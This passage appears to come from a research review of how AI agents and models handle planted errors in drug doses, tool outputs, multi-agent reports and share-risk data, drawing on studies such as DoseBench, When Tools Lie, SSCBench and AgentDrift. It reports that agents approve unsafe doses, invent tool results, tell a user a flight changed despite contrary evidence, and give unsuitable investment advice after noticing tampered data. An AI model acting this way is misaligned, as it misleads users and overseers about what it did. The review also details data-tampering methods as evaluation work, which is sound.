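The fourth system, Gemini 2.5 Flash, raised false alarms on 11 of the clean cases. Even GPT-5's 8 false alarms would burden a pharmacy. If one prescription in ten contained an error, only about 27% of GPT-5's warnings would be correct.

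The ranking is less firm than the table suggests. Microsoft had moved Copilot to GPT-5 that month, so the top two systems may have differed mainly in the software around the model. GPT-5 scored only 3 cases below Copilot in the first round, and when Abu-Farha and colleagues repeated the test two weeks later, GPT-5 gave a different response in about 8 of the 60 cases.

These detection rates are much higher than those in the Singapore trial, probably because the cases were simpler. Each had complete information and at most one error, whereas the patients in Singapore typically had 13 medication orders. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) found a similar pattern in clinical notes. Models often handled dose errors well when the drug, dose and route appeared together in the usual form, but often missed errors that required them to connect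 separate sentences. One example would be a dose that is wrong only because of a kidney test result earlier in the notes. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, which used questions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists, five models were good at spotting wrong dosage forms and routes but missed many errors in prescriptions for children and cancer patients.

Both trials with patient cases report results by type of error or by medical field, not by the size of the dose error. They therefore can't show whether models catch a doubled dose less reliably than a tenfold overdose caused by a misplaced decimal point. ClashEval includes tenfold errors, but its range stops far short of the thousandfold overdose caused by writing milligrams instead of micrograms.

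A checker can also miss very large errors if it doesn't check the number. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted errors in AI-written answers to health questions and had language models grade the original and altered answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or shouldn't contain. In one illustration, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored the same as the safe original. If no criterion mentions the dose, making the error larger has little effect on the score.

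Farrow and colleagues then checked each claim in 380 pairs of answers that the rubrics had failed to separate against search results. This flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged something in 55% of the unaltered answers, but nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been right.

### Applying a dosing rule

A model may miss a wrong dose because it can't calculate the right one, but the calculations seem to be easy. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 nurses and three models on nine questions about children's doses, and ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.0 answered all nine correctly.

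*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that everyday questions are harder. Its test, DoseBench, consists of 230 questions, mostly from Reddit, about whether an adult may take a certain dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) or ibuprofen. The questions contain no planted errors. The model has to answer yes, no, or that it can't tell from the information given. The right answers follow the products' labels.

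The eight models got between 44.8% and 62.2% of the questions right, while answering "no" every time would have scored 49.6%. They approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the rules prohibit. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total was within the daily maximum of 4,000 mg, but it overlooked the limit of 1,000 mg for a single dose.

Kousar and colleagues also added a checklist to the prompt, reminding the model to check the strength, earlier doses, timing, 24-hour total and any missing information. In another version, they supplied the facts from the labels. The two newest models responded as follows.

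| Added to the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini: correct answers | GPT-5.4-mini: prohibited doses approved | GPT-5.6-terra: correct answers | GPT-5.6-terra: prohibited doses approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.2% | 22.8% | 54.8% | 14.9% |
| Checklist | 30.9% | 0.0% | 42.6% | 5.3% |
| Label facts | 65.7% | 28.9% | 67.0% | 14.9% |
| Both | 60.4% | 14.9% | 62.2% | 12.3% |

With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini stopped approving prohibited doses, but it got fewer questions right than it would have by always answering "yes" (32.2%). It much more often answered that it couldn't tell. The checklist reduced wrong approvals in all eight models, while accuracy rose in four and fell in the other four. For the two models in the table, the checklist had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for raising an alarm.

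The label facts improved accuracy in all eight models, so some of the mistakes came from a lack of knowledge about the limits. But even with the facts, the best model got a third of the questions wrong. The facts also made six of the eight models worse at detecting when information was missing.

Five of the eight models were fairly small open-weight ones, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models. Still, as with arithmetic, an evaluator who alters doses should test separately whether the model can apply the dosing rule.

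### Numerical size and harm

Percentage error is a poor measure of how harmful a wrong dose is, because drugs differ in how far the harmful dose lies above the effective one. The label of Extra Strength Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, sets a limit of 3,000 mg in 24 hours. Someone who takes 3,600 mg exceeds that limit by 20% but stays below the general daily maximum of 4,000 mg. Digoxin and lithium are toxic at levels close to their effective ones, so a dose 20% too high could be dangerous, especially for a patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. Too low a dose can also do harm, for example by leaving an infection untreated.

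The size of an error is an even poorer guide to its harm when the error is in a threshold. Suppose a label says to halve the dose when kidney function falls below 30 units, and an evaluator changes this to 25. The threshold is off by only 17%, and most patients would get the same dose as before, but a patient at 27 would get twice the right dose. Farrow and colleagues include errors of this kind, such as changing a blood pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85. They had clinicians review pairs of original and altered answers. Threshold and dose errors were among the types the clinicians most consistently judged capable of changing a diagnosis or treatment, and among those the rubrics detected least often.

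A clinical test therefore needs to establish how large an error must be for the model to detect it and, for each drug and kind of patient, how large it must be to cause harm. Suppose a model has a detection threshold of 30% and a curve as steep as in the earlier ordering example. If one drug becomes harmful at double the right dose, the model will detect about 89% of errors of that size. If another becomes harmful at 15% above the right dose, the model will detect only about 23%. A 30% threshold might be acceptable for the first drug but far too high for the second.

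Ong and colleagues had pharmacists and physicians grade the possible harm from each of the 91 planted errors. The graders rated 29 as capable of serious harm, 48 as moderate, and 14 as minor or harmless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 52% of the serious errors and 51% of all errors, so the serious ones were apparently no easier for it to spot.

An error's harm is also harder to establish than its size. Estimating harm directly would require a full patient history, so Farrow and colleagues asked whether an error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Even so, the two clinicians who reviewed each pair of answers agreed on only 81 of 117 pairs. Agreement rose to 84% without four types of error whose effects this question captures badly, such as overconfidence and invented evidence. An evaluator should have at least two clinicians grade each altered dose before the test, and publish the grades next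 to the error sizes so that others can apply a different standard of harm.

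## One altered figure in a longer task

In the dosing tests, a model reads a document or a patient case and answers once, while an agent that restocks a shop looks up daily sales, calculates the order, gets a price from the supplier, books a delivery and reports to the manager. If the sales tool returns 60 units a day instead of 40, the order comes to 60 × 9 + 120 = 660 units instead of 480, and the price and delivery will match the wrong order. The report may mention only the 660 units and their cost, so the manager would have to redo the work to find the mistake.

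More steps also give the agent more chances to recover. It might open the sales records later for another reason, see the figure 40, and correct the order without mentioning it.

Kraishan (2026) measured noticing and recovery separately in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. Six models worked through 24 tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares, with simulated tools. In most trials, software made one tool call return either an error message or a wrong result in the right format, such as a number altered by 20% to 60%. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of trials with a wrong result. The lower figure somewhat overstates how often the models noticed wrong results, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly.

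Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it left the files, bookings and so on in the same state as a normal run by the same model. After a wrong result, 60.4% of trials recovered, only slightly below the 63.3% rate at which two normal runs matched each other. But this measure would miss cases where an agent only reads a wrong value and misinforms the user without changing any bookings.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, noticed fewer faults than the ordinary versions of the same models, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. The two groups recovered about equally often. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes software that warns an agent when a tool result breaks a known rule. Agents completed more tasks with these warnings, and the gain came from a list of tools they could use to recover, not from extra detail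 about the fault.

### Required and optional checks

The simplest remedy is to ask the agent to check. Such an instruction helped somewhat in Yang and colleagues' single-step arithmetic. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was as expected. The two versions noticed 59.6% of wrong results with the instruction and 60.6% without it.

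*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compared stronger measures, using 31 problems in algebra, calculus, number theory and arithmetic. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved them with calculation tools. The researchers altered at most one tool result per trial, and later calls worked normally. For example, the tool returned 31.2 for the integral of 4x² from 1 to 3, which is 10% below the correct value of 104/3, or about 34.7.

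The first policy, B0, has no checking step. Both models solved every graded problem when the tools worked. With one altered result, Haiku's accuracy fell to 72.4% and Sonnet's to 81.5%.

Under B1, the software holds back the agent's first answer and prompts the agent to check its reasoning, tool use and answer before resubmitting. Under B2, the agent can ask a fresh copy of the model for a review. The reviewer sees only the problem and the disputed result, so the agent's reasoning can't influence it. Under B3, the agent can use a tool that checks a result by a different mathematical route, for example by substituting solutions back into the equation. The agent decides whether to use the B2 and B3 checks.

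| Policy | Haiku, with an altered result | Sonnet, with an altered result | Clean trials in which the model distrusted a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0: no checking step | 72.4% | 81.5% | not applicable |
| B1: required review | 100% | 100% | 3.2% |
| B2: optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% | 80.0% | 0% |
| B3: optional checking tool | 79.3% | 84.6% | 0% |

The fifth policy, B4, restarts the whole problem once the agent has explicitly detected an error. All 81 graded restarts ended with the right answer. But B4 only applies after detection, so its score isn't comparable with the other policies' scores, and the paper gives no rate of distrust for it.

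B2 and B3 were barely better than no check, mostly because the agents seldom used them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 altered trials and the checking tool in 19 of 55. When they used either one, the final answer was right in 25 of 26 cases. The checks might not work as well if agents always used them, since an agent may ask for a check mainly when it already suspects something is wrong.

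The agents also made checks of their own, such as redoing a sum by hand. Including these, they made some kind of check in 78 of the 109 altered trials under B2 and B3, and got 76 of those right. They got 12 right of the 31 trials in which they made no check.

The models could usually have done the calculation themselves. One problem asked for the remainder when 84 × 86 + 16 is divided by 19. The right answer is 1, but the tool returned 0. Under B2, Sonnet correctly calculated the total as 7,240, then wrote that the remainder was 0 and submitted 0. Under B1, Sonnet also submitted 0 at first, but when told to review its work, it did the division and found the remainder of 1.

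Some of the recovery behind B1's perfect score may have come from agents trying again without suspecting an error. Only one call went wrong, so an agent that repeated it got the right result. This happened in 11 of the 55 altered trials under B1. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi also point out that their problems are easy enough to solve without tools. A model might do worse at reviewing a forecast that it could not calculate itself.

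The rates of distrust are uncertain too. The 3.2% under B1 means that each model showed distrust in one of its 31 clean trials, which did not lead to a wrong answer. Even if the true rate were 5%, seeing no false alarms in 31 trials would be unsurprising.

In 96.4% of the trials in which the error reached the agent, it was in the first tool result, so the test provides little evidence about errors that appear late in a task. In the eight trials with a later error, no agent explicitly flagged it, but all eight ended with the right answer. The eight trials came from only two problems, but counting warnings alone would miss these recoveries.

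### Checking compared with trying again

*When Tools Silently Lie*, the benchmark of data-analysis agents, directly tests whether checking a result helps more than trying again. The agents answer questions about small tables of sales, stock, advertising campaigns and clinics. The software changes what a tool returns but not the table, so the agent can usually find the right answer by reading the rows.

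In the main evaluation, a GPT model attempted 118 tasks in three software frameworks for building agents. Its success rate fell from 0.99 to 0.67 in LangGraph, from 0.98 to 0.59 in smolagents and from 0.92 to 0.66 in AutoGen.

*When Tools Silently Lie* divides the errors into numerical and semantic errors. A numerical error changes a quantity, ratio or ranking, for example by multiplying an average. A semantic error changes what a figure refers to. In one task, Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the tool reported this amount for Store A. Checking the size of the number would not reveal that mistake, because the number is correct. The following results are averages over the three frameworks on a smaller set of 34 numerical and 24 semantic tasks.

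| Model | Numerical: clean | Numerical: altered | Semantic: clean | Semantic: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.86 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Numerical errors did more damage than semantic ones to the GPT and Claude models, while the two did about equal damage to Qwen. This is a little surprising, since an agent can catch a wrong average by recalculating it. But the agents checked in only 21% of the runs that contained a wrongly scaled total or average, and in 67% of those with an out-of-date description of the data. The kind of semantic error also mattered, and agents still succeeded 96% of the time when the software swapped the meanings of two columns.

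The researchers then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the 118 tasks under four procedures. One ran the agent once. Double-pass ran it twice, without showing the second run the first one's work, and used the second answer. Verification-only gave the second run the first answer as an untrusted claim and told it to check the data. Generic Guard added a list of things to look for, such as wrong units and figures under the wrong label.

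| Procedure | Success with an altered result |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.89 |
| Double-pass | 1.00 |
| Verification-only | 0.90 |
| Generic Guard | 0.97 |

The plain second attempt did best. The software altered only one result across both runs, so the second run usually worked with correct data. An evaluator who had compared Generic Guard only with a single run might have credited the checklist with a gain that a retry would also have produced.

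The low score for Verification-only may partly be a scoring error. People also judged answers to 20 tasks, ten from this set and ten new ones. They marked all the Verification-only answers to altered tasks correct, whereas the automatic scorer had passed only 80%. Double-pass also scored 100% with the human judges, so there is still no sign that an instruction to check works better than trying again. All three two-run procedures took roughly twice as long as a single run.

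A further experiment controlled whether the tool repeated its error in the second run. Haiku first answered 24 questions about public data on penguins, cars and bicycle rentals, after a tool returned a figure that was 25% too high or too low. It then either reviewed its answer or started over, and received a new result from the same tool. When the new result was correct, Haiku got 47 of 48 answers right after reviewing and 48 of 48 after starting over. When the new result contained the same error, Haiku got none right either way.

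The raw rows were correct and available in that last case, but no agent successfully queried them. By contrast, in 10 of the 48 reviews where the new result was correct, the agent also ran some other query on the data. Perhaps those agents looked further because the new figure contradicted the old one, while agents that got the same wrong figure twice saw no reason to. An evaluator who wants to test whether agents check figures should therefore keep the fault in place when the agent repeats the call, and make sure the agent can get the right value some other way.

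### The right result for the wrong city

In these tests, the tool's answer is false. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* examines a different case, in which the tool works correctly but receives the wrong input. Suppose the agent asks for the weather in London. Before the tool runs, the software changes London to Manchester, so the agent receives Manchester's weather. In other tasks, the software substituted another patient's identifier, a related drug or a date 180 days away. The agent has already written the call when the change is made, so it can't object to the input. It can only notice that the result doesn't fit the request, and then call the tool again.

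Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in the clean runs to 74.5% in the altered ones. The clean rate was high partly because the prompt didn't list the inputs that each tool expects, which caused many calls to fail even when nothing was altered. In the 376 pairs in which every call in the altered run was valid, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

Agents rarely both noticed the substitution and repeated the call correctly. The change turned 286 right answers into wrong ones, and in 157 of these runs the agent never made the call with the right input. In 152 of the 157, the input the agent had originally written was correct. Another 39 runs ended in a refusal, which counts as an error here, although refusing may be sensible for an agent that has received the wrong patient's record. The seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do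 better.

The study's earlier scoring method nearly hid the effect. The figures above come from *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, which uses simulated tools whose correct output a program can reproduce, and compares answers with that output. In an earlier version of the study, language models compared the answers with stored references that only described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". When a panel of three such judges scored the same 1,085 pairs, the measured increase in errors was only 2.5 points. With a simple word match, measured errors fell by 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city can still contain words from the reference.

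### Errors that never reach the agent

In a longer task, an agent often never receives the planted error, because it chooses which tools to call. In the wrong-city study, Gemini 2.0 Flash called no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs. It usually made up results without looking anything up, so the software had no call to alter. Its error rate therefore barely changed, from 94.9% to 95.4%, which could be mistaken for resistance to the altered inputs.

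*When Tools Silently Lie* has a milder form of the problem. The altered result reached the agent in 86% of runs in LangGraph and AutoGen, and in 74% in smolagents. The success rates include every run, so the falls of 0.26 to 0.39 understate the effect on agents that received the altered result. If the other runs succeeded as often as clean ones, the fall among those agents was about 0.37 in LangGraph, 0.53 in smolagents and 0.30 in AutoGen.

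The same dilution can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose one ordering agent calls the forecasting tool in all 100 altered tasks and adopts the wrong order in 40. Another calls it in only 50 of the 100 and adopts the wrong order in 25. Over all tasks, the second agent has the lower adoption rate, at 25% compared with 40%. But it adopted 50% of the errors it saw, compared with 40% for the first agent, so it handled them worse.

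For this reason, *When Tools Silently Lie* calculates its rates of checking, adoption and recovery only from runs that received an altered result. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi likewise excluded 27 of their 248 altered trials because the agent never called the tool that would have returned the error. After such exclusions, however, two agents' results may come from different tasks, and one set may have been harder. It is safer to compare the agents on tasks in which both received the error, and to publish the delivery rate as well.

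The evaluator also has to confirm that the software changed the right number. An audit of *When Tools Silently Lie* flagged 204 of 3,319 recorded alterations. The operation meant to reverse a number's sign had changed the first number in the tool's output, which wasn't always the answer. It sometimes changed only part of a longer number or turned 0 into −0. When the flagged cases were left out, the share of agents that accepted a false answer without checking rose by about one to three percentage points, depending on the framework. Comparing each altered result with its original, as Ballı did with altered sentences, would expose such faults.

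A correct copy of the figure can also remain beside the altered one. In the experiment with penguins, cars and bicycles, the tool gave each figure once as a number and twice as text. When the software altered only the numeric copy, Haiku still answered 20 of 24 questions correctly. When it altered all three copies, Haiku answered none correctly. An evaluator who altered only the numeric copy would have greatly overestimated how well Haiku resists errors.

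Even when an agent receives the whole error, it may not have a chance to recognise it in time. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated shop and airline tasks. In one example, the user wants to change a flight, and the tool returns a success message but leaves the reservation as it was. One agent tells the user that the flight has changed, then opens the reservation and finds the old flight. Another opens the reservation first, sees the old flight, and still tells the user that the flight has changed. Only the second agent had evidence against the success message before passing it on.

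In 44 runs, the agent relied on the altered figure and saw evidence against it at some point. The agent saw that evidence before first using the figure in 17 of these runs, and afterwards in the other 27. An adoption rate alone combines the two situations. An evaluator who wants to say that agents ignore contradictory evidence should count only the runs in which the agent saw the evidence before using the figure.

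### Checks at every handover or only at the end

Some systems divide a long task among several agents, each of which sees only the previous agent's text. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a chain of four agents built to answer questions about company accounts. The researcher agent extracts figures from official filings, the analyst calculates changes and ratios, the writer turns them into a report, and the reviewer checks that the report is consistent.

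In the illustration, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, an error of about 13%. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase in costs, and the writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems. The reviewer, who has no source documents, approves the report.

A program planted 346 errors in the researcher's answers to 140 questions. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and raised or lowered percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. Four models then looked for suspicious figures in the researcher's text without access to the filings.

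| Model | Dollar amounts found, of 270 | Large numbers found, of 27 | Percentages found, of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49.3% | 37.0% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.6% | 55.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.1% | 85.2% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.6% | 81.5% | 98.0% |

All four models were best at finding altered percentages, but those errors were often larger in relative terms. A 10% profit margin that moves by 3 to 12 points is off by 30% to 120%, while a cost that is 15% too high may look normal to a model that hasn't seen the accounts. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for the four models, so Qwen may have found more errors partly because it flagged figures more readily.

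The errors became harder to spot as the text passed along the chain. GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of them in the researcher's text, 60.4% after the analyst, 53.2% after the writer and 50.9% in the final version.

Singh and Pawar next tested where checks catch the most errors, this time using a program that compared the figures with known reference values. Without a check, 60.7% of the errors reached the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with a check at every handover. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%.

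This is good evidence for checking early, but weak evidence that a late check finds few errors. No agent revised the report after the final check, so that check could hardly have reduced the number of surviving errors, however many it found. In a fairer comparison, the report would go back for correction after the final check.

The reported decline between the checks is also partly due to how Singh and Pawar calculated it. They conclude that errors become almost impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative, because the third check caught only 10.7% of all 346 errors. But earlier checks had already removed many of these, and only 24.6% were still present in the writer's text. The third check caught roughly 43% of those that remained.

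Checking at every handover lowered the reports' internal consistency, as rated by a model on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.93, compared with 4.44 for reports with one check at the end. The program intervened 266 times and rejected a correct value only once. But in 87 of the 266 cases, the next agent removed the wrong figure without supplying the right one, which left a gap in the report. The ratings could not reflect the greater accuracy, because the model that gave them had no access to the correct figures.

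## Investment advice based on altered product data

A score for the quality of an agent's work can also miss a planted error because it doesn't measure what the error damages. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) found this with agents that recommend shares to investors. When the researchers reversed the shares' risk scores, the agents recommended shares that were too risky for the investor, but an ordinary score for recommendation quality hardly changed.

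*AgentDrift*, from March 2026, covers seven models. A newer version, *Sell Me This Stock*, which the researchers presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers eight models and adds several tests of why the agents fail. With altered data, the agents recommended at least one unsuitable share in 65% to 93% of turns in the first version and 65% to 99% in the newer one, depending on the model.

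### Two runs of each conversation

The researchers used ten clients' conversations from Conv-FinRe, a public dataset of dialogues about investing. Each conversation has 23 turns. In each turn, the client writes a message, and the agent looks up shares with a market data tool, optionally searches the news, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The agent also keeps a short memory of the client's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and recent decisions.

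Every model went through each conversation twice, once with correct tool data and once with altered data. The client's messages were the same in both runs, which makes the runs easy to compare but also means that the client never objects to bad advice.

The dataset covers ten shares, and the researchers gave each a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). A client with a low risk tolerance should get no share scored above 2, and a client with a moderate tolerance should get none above 3. Five of the ten clients had a low tolerance and the other five had a moderate one.

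In the altered run, the software made four changes in every turn:

- It replaced each risk score r with 6 − r, so that 1 became 5, 2 became 4, and 3 stayed the same.
- For shares with a true score of 4 or 5, it multiplied the volatility and the maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) by 0.3 and the expected return by 1.5. For shares with a true score of 1 or 2, it doubled the volatility and drawdown and halved the expected return.
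- It added TQQQ, a fund that triples the movements of the Nasdaq share index, with a risk score of 1.
- It put three false headlines above the real news. One reported that analysts now considered Tesla a low-risk share.

*AgentDrift* illustrates the changes to the figures with two shares.

| Share | Data | Risk score | Volatility | Maximum drawdown | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | Correct | 1 | 12% | 8% | 6% |
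| Procter & Gamble | Altered | 5 | 24% | 16% | 3% |
| Tesla | Correct | 5 | 55% | 40% | 18% |
| Tesla | Altered | 1 | 17% | 12% | 27% |

One client had debts, tolerated little risk and wanted steady income. With correct data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first recommended Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil, which all have a risk score of 1 or 2. With altered data, it recommended Simon Property, 3M and Amazon, which all have a true score of 4. Both times, Claude followed the sensible rule of choosing only shares with a displayed score of 2 or less.

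### A ranking score that ignores risk

The ordinary quality score was normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which measures how well a ranked list puts the most relevant products first. It adds up the products' relevance grades, giving less weight to products lower in the list, and divides the sum by the highest sum any order could reach. The penalised version, sNDCG, sets the grade of every unsuitable product to zero.

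Suppose a cautious client can choose from three products. A is safe with a relevance grade of 3, B is speculative with a grade of 3, and C is safe with a grade of 2. In a common form of NDCG, the three places have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. The best possible order puts A and B in the first two places and C last, which gives a weighted sum of 3 + 1.89 + 1 = 5.89.

| Data | Order | Sum | NDCG | Sum without B | sNDCG |
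|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A, C, B | 5.76 | 0.98 | 4.26 | 0.72 |
| Altered | B, C, A | 5.76 | 0.98 | 2.76 | 0.47 |

The altered data made A and B swap places. NDCG stays the same because they are equally relevant, while sNDCG falls by about a third because a safe product has lost first place to a speculative one. (This example divides both versions by 5.89, but the fall would be the same with any other fixed maximum.)

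The study found a similar pattern.

| Model | NDCG, correct data | NDCG, altered data | sNDCG, correct data | sNDCG, altered data | Turns with an unsuitable share, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.654 | 0.632 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 64.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.656 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.298 | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.692 | 0.700 | 0.384 | 0.305 | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.651 | 0.707 | 0.383 | 0.218 | 87.4% |
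| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.443 | 0.333 | 88.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.508 | 0.335 | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.744 | 0.723 | 0.467 | 0.290 | 92.6% |

Four of the seven models got a higher NDCG with the altered data. The penalised score fell for all seven, though hardly at all for Qwen2.5-7B. *AgentDrift* reports falls of 26% to 49%, which seem to be averages of many separate ratios. The average scores in the table fall by 2% to 43%.

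One possible reason is that the risky shares in this dataset also tended to have good relevance grades. To test this, Wu and colleagues reassigned the risk scores so that the riskiest shares were the least relevant. Claude's NDCG with altered data was still about 95% of its NDCG with correct data. Adjusting the relevance grades to each client's risk tolerance didn't expose the problem either, and only the explicit penalty did.

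### Unsuitable advice without any alteration

With correct data, the seven models already recommended an unsuitable stock in 46% to 78% of turns, so the range of 65% to 93% with altered data makes the alteration look more harmful than it was. Claude's rate was 78.3% with correct data, and the alteration added about 14 percentage points.

The rate was so high partly because a single unsuitable share makes a turn count as a violation. In the example with three products, both lists would count as unsuitable because both contain B. Claude usually listed three or four shares, and only four of the ten suited a client with a low risk tolerance. Some clients also asked for risk. In turn 12 of one conversation, a client with a stated low tolerance reports buying Tesla and feeling "more aggressive", and Claude includes Tesla in its list even with correct data. That may be reasonable service, but it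 counts as a violation.

The length of the lists also complicates the comparison between models, because a longer list has more chances to include an unsuitable share. Wu and colleagues argue that stronger models aren't safer, since the model with the best quality score gave unsuitable recommendations in 99.1% of turns. They attribute this to stronger models following tool data more faithfully. However, the seven models rank in nearly the same order by list length as by rate of unsuitable turns. With altered data, Qwen2.5-7B listed 1.5 shares on average, while Claude listed 3.4.

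### Which alterations mattered

The researchers also made some of the changes separately, using Claude.

| Altered data | Turns with an unsuitable share |
|---|---|
| None | 78.3% |
| Headlines only | 78.7% |
| Volatility, drawdown and return only | 83.9% |
| Risk scores only | 84.3% |
| All four changes | 92.6% |

False headlines alone may have had no effect on the recommendations, although *AgentDrift* concludes that they changed them significantly. On a measure that is 0 when two sets of recommendations are identical, the run with false headlines differed from the clean run by 0.176. In the paper's own control, two clean runs differed from each other by 0.174. With all four changes, the difference was 0.384, well above this normal variation.

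Larger changes to the risk scores didn't always lead to more turns with an unsuitable share. The proportion of turns containing one was 80.9% when the software moved each score a quarter of the way towards its reversed value, 96.1% when it moved each score halfway, and 92.6% when it reversed the scores fully. The peak is probably a result of the scale. Halfway between r and 6 − r is always 3, so every share has the same risk score and the agent can't use the scores to tell safe shares from risky ones.

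### Where the failure lies

Bad advice could build up through the agent's memory. In one conversation, Claude raised the client's recorded risk tolerance from low to moderate in the third turn, partly because the list of recent decisions now included Simon Property and Amazon. Claude had recommended both shares based on false data.

To separate the two causes, the researchers reset Claude's memory before every turn to its state in the clean run, so that only the current turn's tool data was false. Unsuitable shares still appeared in 94.8% of turns. When they instead combined correct tool data with the memory from the altered run, the rate was 83.0%, about 5 points above the clean rate. The newer version likewise attributes 95% of the violations to the current turn's data. Clearing the agent's memory would therefore help little while the tool still returns false figures.

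The newer version also had the model check its own work, but this failed because the model used the same altered data for the check. The false figures were also consistent with one another, since Tesla's low risk score came with low volatility and a small drawdown. In about 5 of 230 altered turns, Claude remarked that the risk scores seemed reversed, but it then accepted the other false figures as evidence that the shares were safe.

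A further test compared the tool's data with the model's existing knowledge of the shares. On a frontier model, this check flagged 99% to 100% of the altered turns, but the recommendations did not become more suitable overall. One published abstract of *Sell Me This Stock* concludes that the agent identifies the tampering but still recommends the stock.

Claude's reasoning provides some evidence for this reading. In 79% of the turns where Claude cited Tesla's altered score of 1, it described 1 as the highest risk, although 1 is the lowest. It knew that Tesla was risky and reinterpreted the scale to fit instead of rejecting the number. It resisted Amazon's altered score of 2 less, and called the stock safe or suitable in 86% of the cases where it cited that score.

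The cross-check may also have flagged turns because of shares that Claude didn't recommend first. One obviously false figure, such as Tesla's, would be enough to flag a turn, but Claude's first recommendations to the ten clients didn't include Tesla. They were mostly Amazon, Simon Property and 3M, whose altered scores are easier to believe. A model could correctly flag a turn without identifying which shares to avoid. An evaluator would have to record flags for each share as well as for each turn to check for this.

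Wu and colleagues also looked for signs of the alteration inside Gemma 3 12B. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features, to compare correct, reversed and randomly shuffled risk scores. Reversing the scores changed the activity differently from shuffling them, and the researchers conclude that the model represents the manipulation internally without acting on it. This is weaker evidence than the cross-check, because two different sets of numbers might produce different activity even if the model did not detect that either was false. In the newer version, directly changing the internal activity recovered less than 6% of the lost safety.

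### High detection and unchanged advice

Here too, the detection rate depends on what counts as a flag. A search of 1,563 altered turns for phrases such as "suspicious" or "data seems off" found no case in which an agent questioned the tool's data. Counting Claude's remarks about reversed scores gives a rate of about 2% for that model, and the cross-check gives 99% to 100% on a frontier model. Neither Claude's remarks nor the cross-check made the recommendations safer. In terms of the four outcomes of a test, the cross-check helped the model register the altered data but not act on it.

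For the indebted client who wanted steady income, GPT-5.2 ignored the altered scores in its first turn and recommended Linde, Procter & Gamble and ExxonMobil. The advice was good, but it did not warn the client that the data was wrong.

An evaluator who adds a check to an agent should therefore measure how much of the damage the check undoes. Claude's rate of unsuitable turns was 78.3% with correct data and 92.6% with altered data, so a check that lowered the rate to about 85% would undo half of the damage. A check on the data is unlikely to lower the rate much below 78%, and with ten clients a small improvement would be easy to miss. An improvement would be easier to detect in the penalised ranking score, which has more room to improve. The evaluator also needs to know the check's false-alarm rate.

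Wu and colleagues conclude that safe use requires checking suitability against a data source the agent can't influence. The failed self-check is good evidence that the second source must not contain the same error. The agent's influence over the source matters less here, because the researchers, not the agent, altered the data.

The evidence that such a source would improve the advice is less complete. *AgentDrift* describes a simple monitor that compares the displayed risk scores with a correct list and raises an alarm if any score differs by more than one point. It would have caught every altered turn for all seven models. But the researchers calculated this from saved runs, so no agent received the alarms and no recommendation changed. The monitor would also miss changes of exactly one point, which were enough to raise Claude's rate of unsuitable turns to 93.9%. An alarm for any difference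 would catch those changes if the correct list is reliable and up to date.

The study is also narrow. It has ten clients and ten shares, and the main test reversed the risk scores the same way in every turn. Real data errors are often less consistent. If a share's risk score is wrong but its volatility is right, the agent can find the contradiction without an outside source. The agents were also prompted to base their advice on the tools, and GPT-5.2 ran with extended reasoning off. A trial with Claude and five invented shoppers gave similar results for retail products, but the researchers consider it too small to generalise from.

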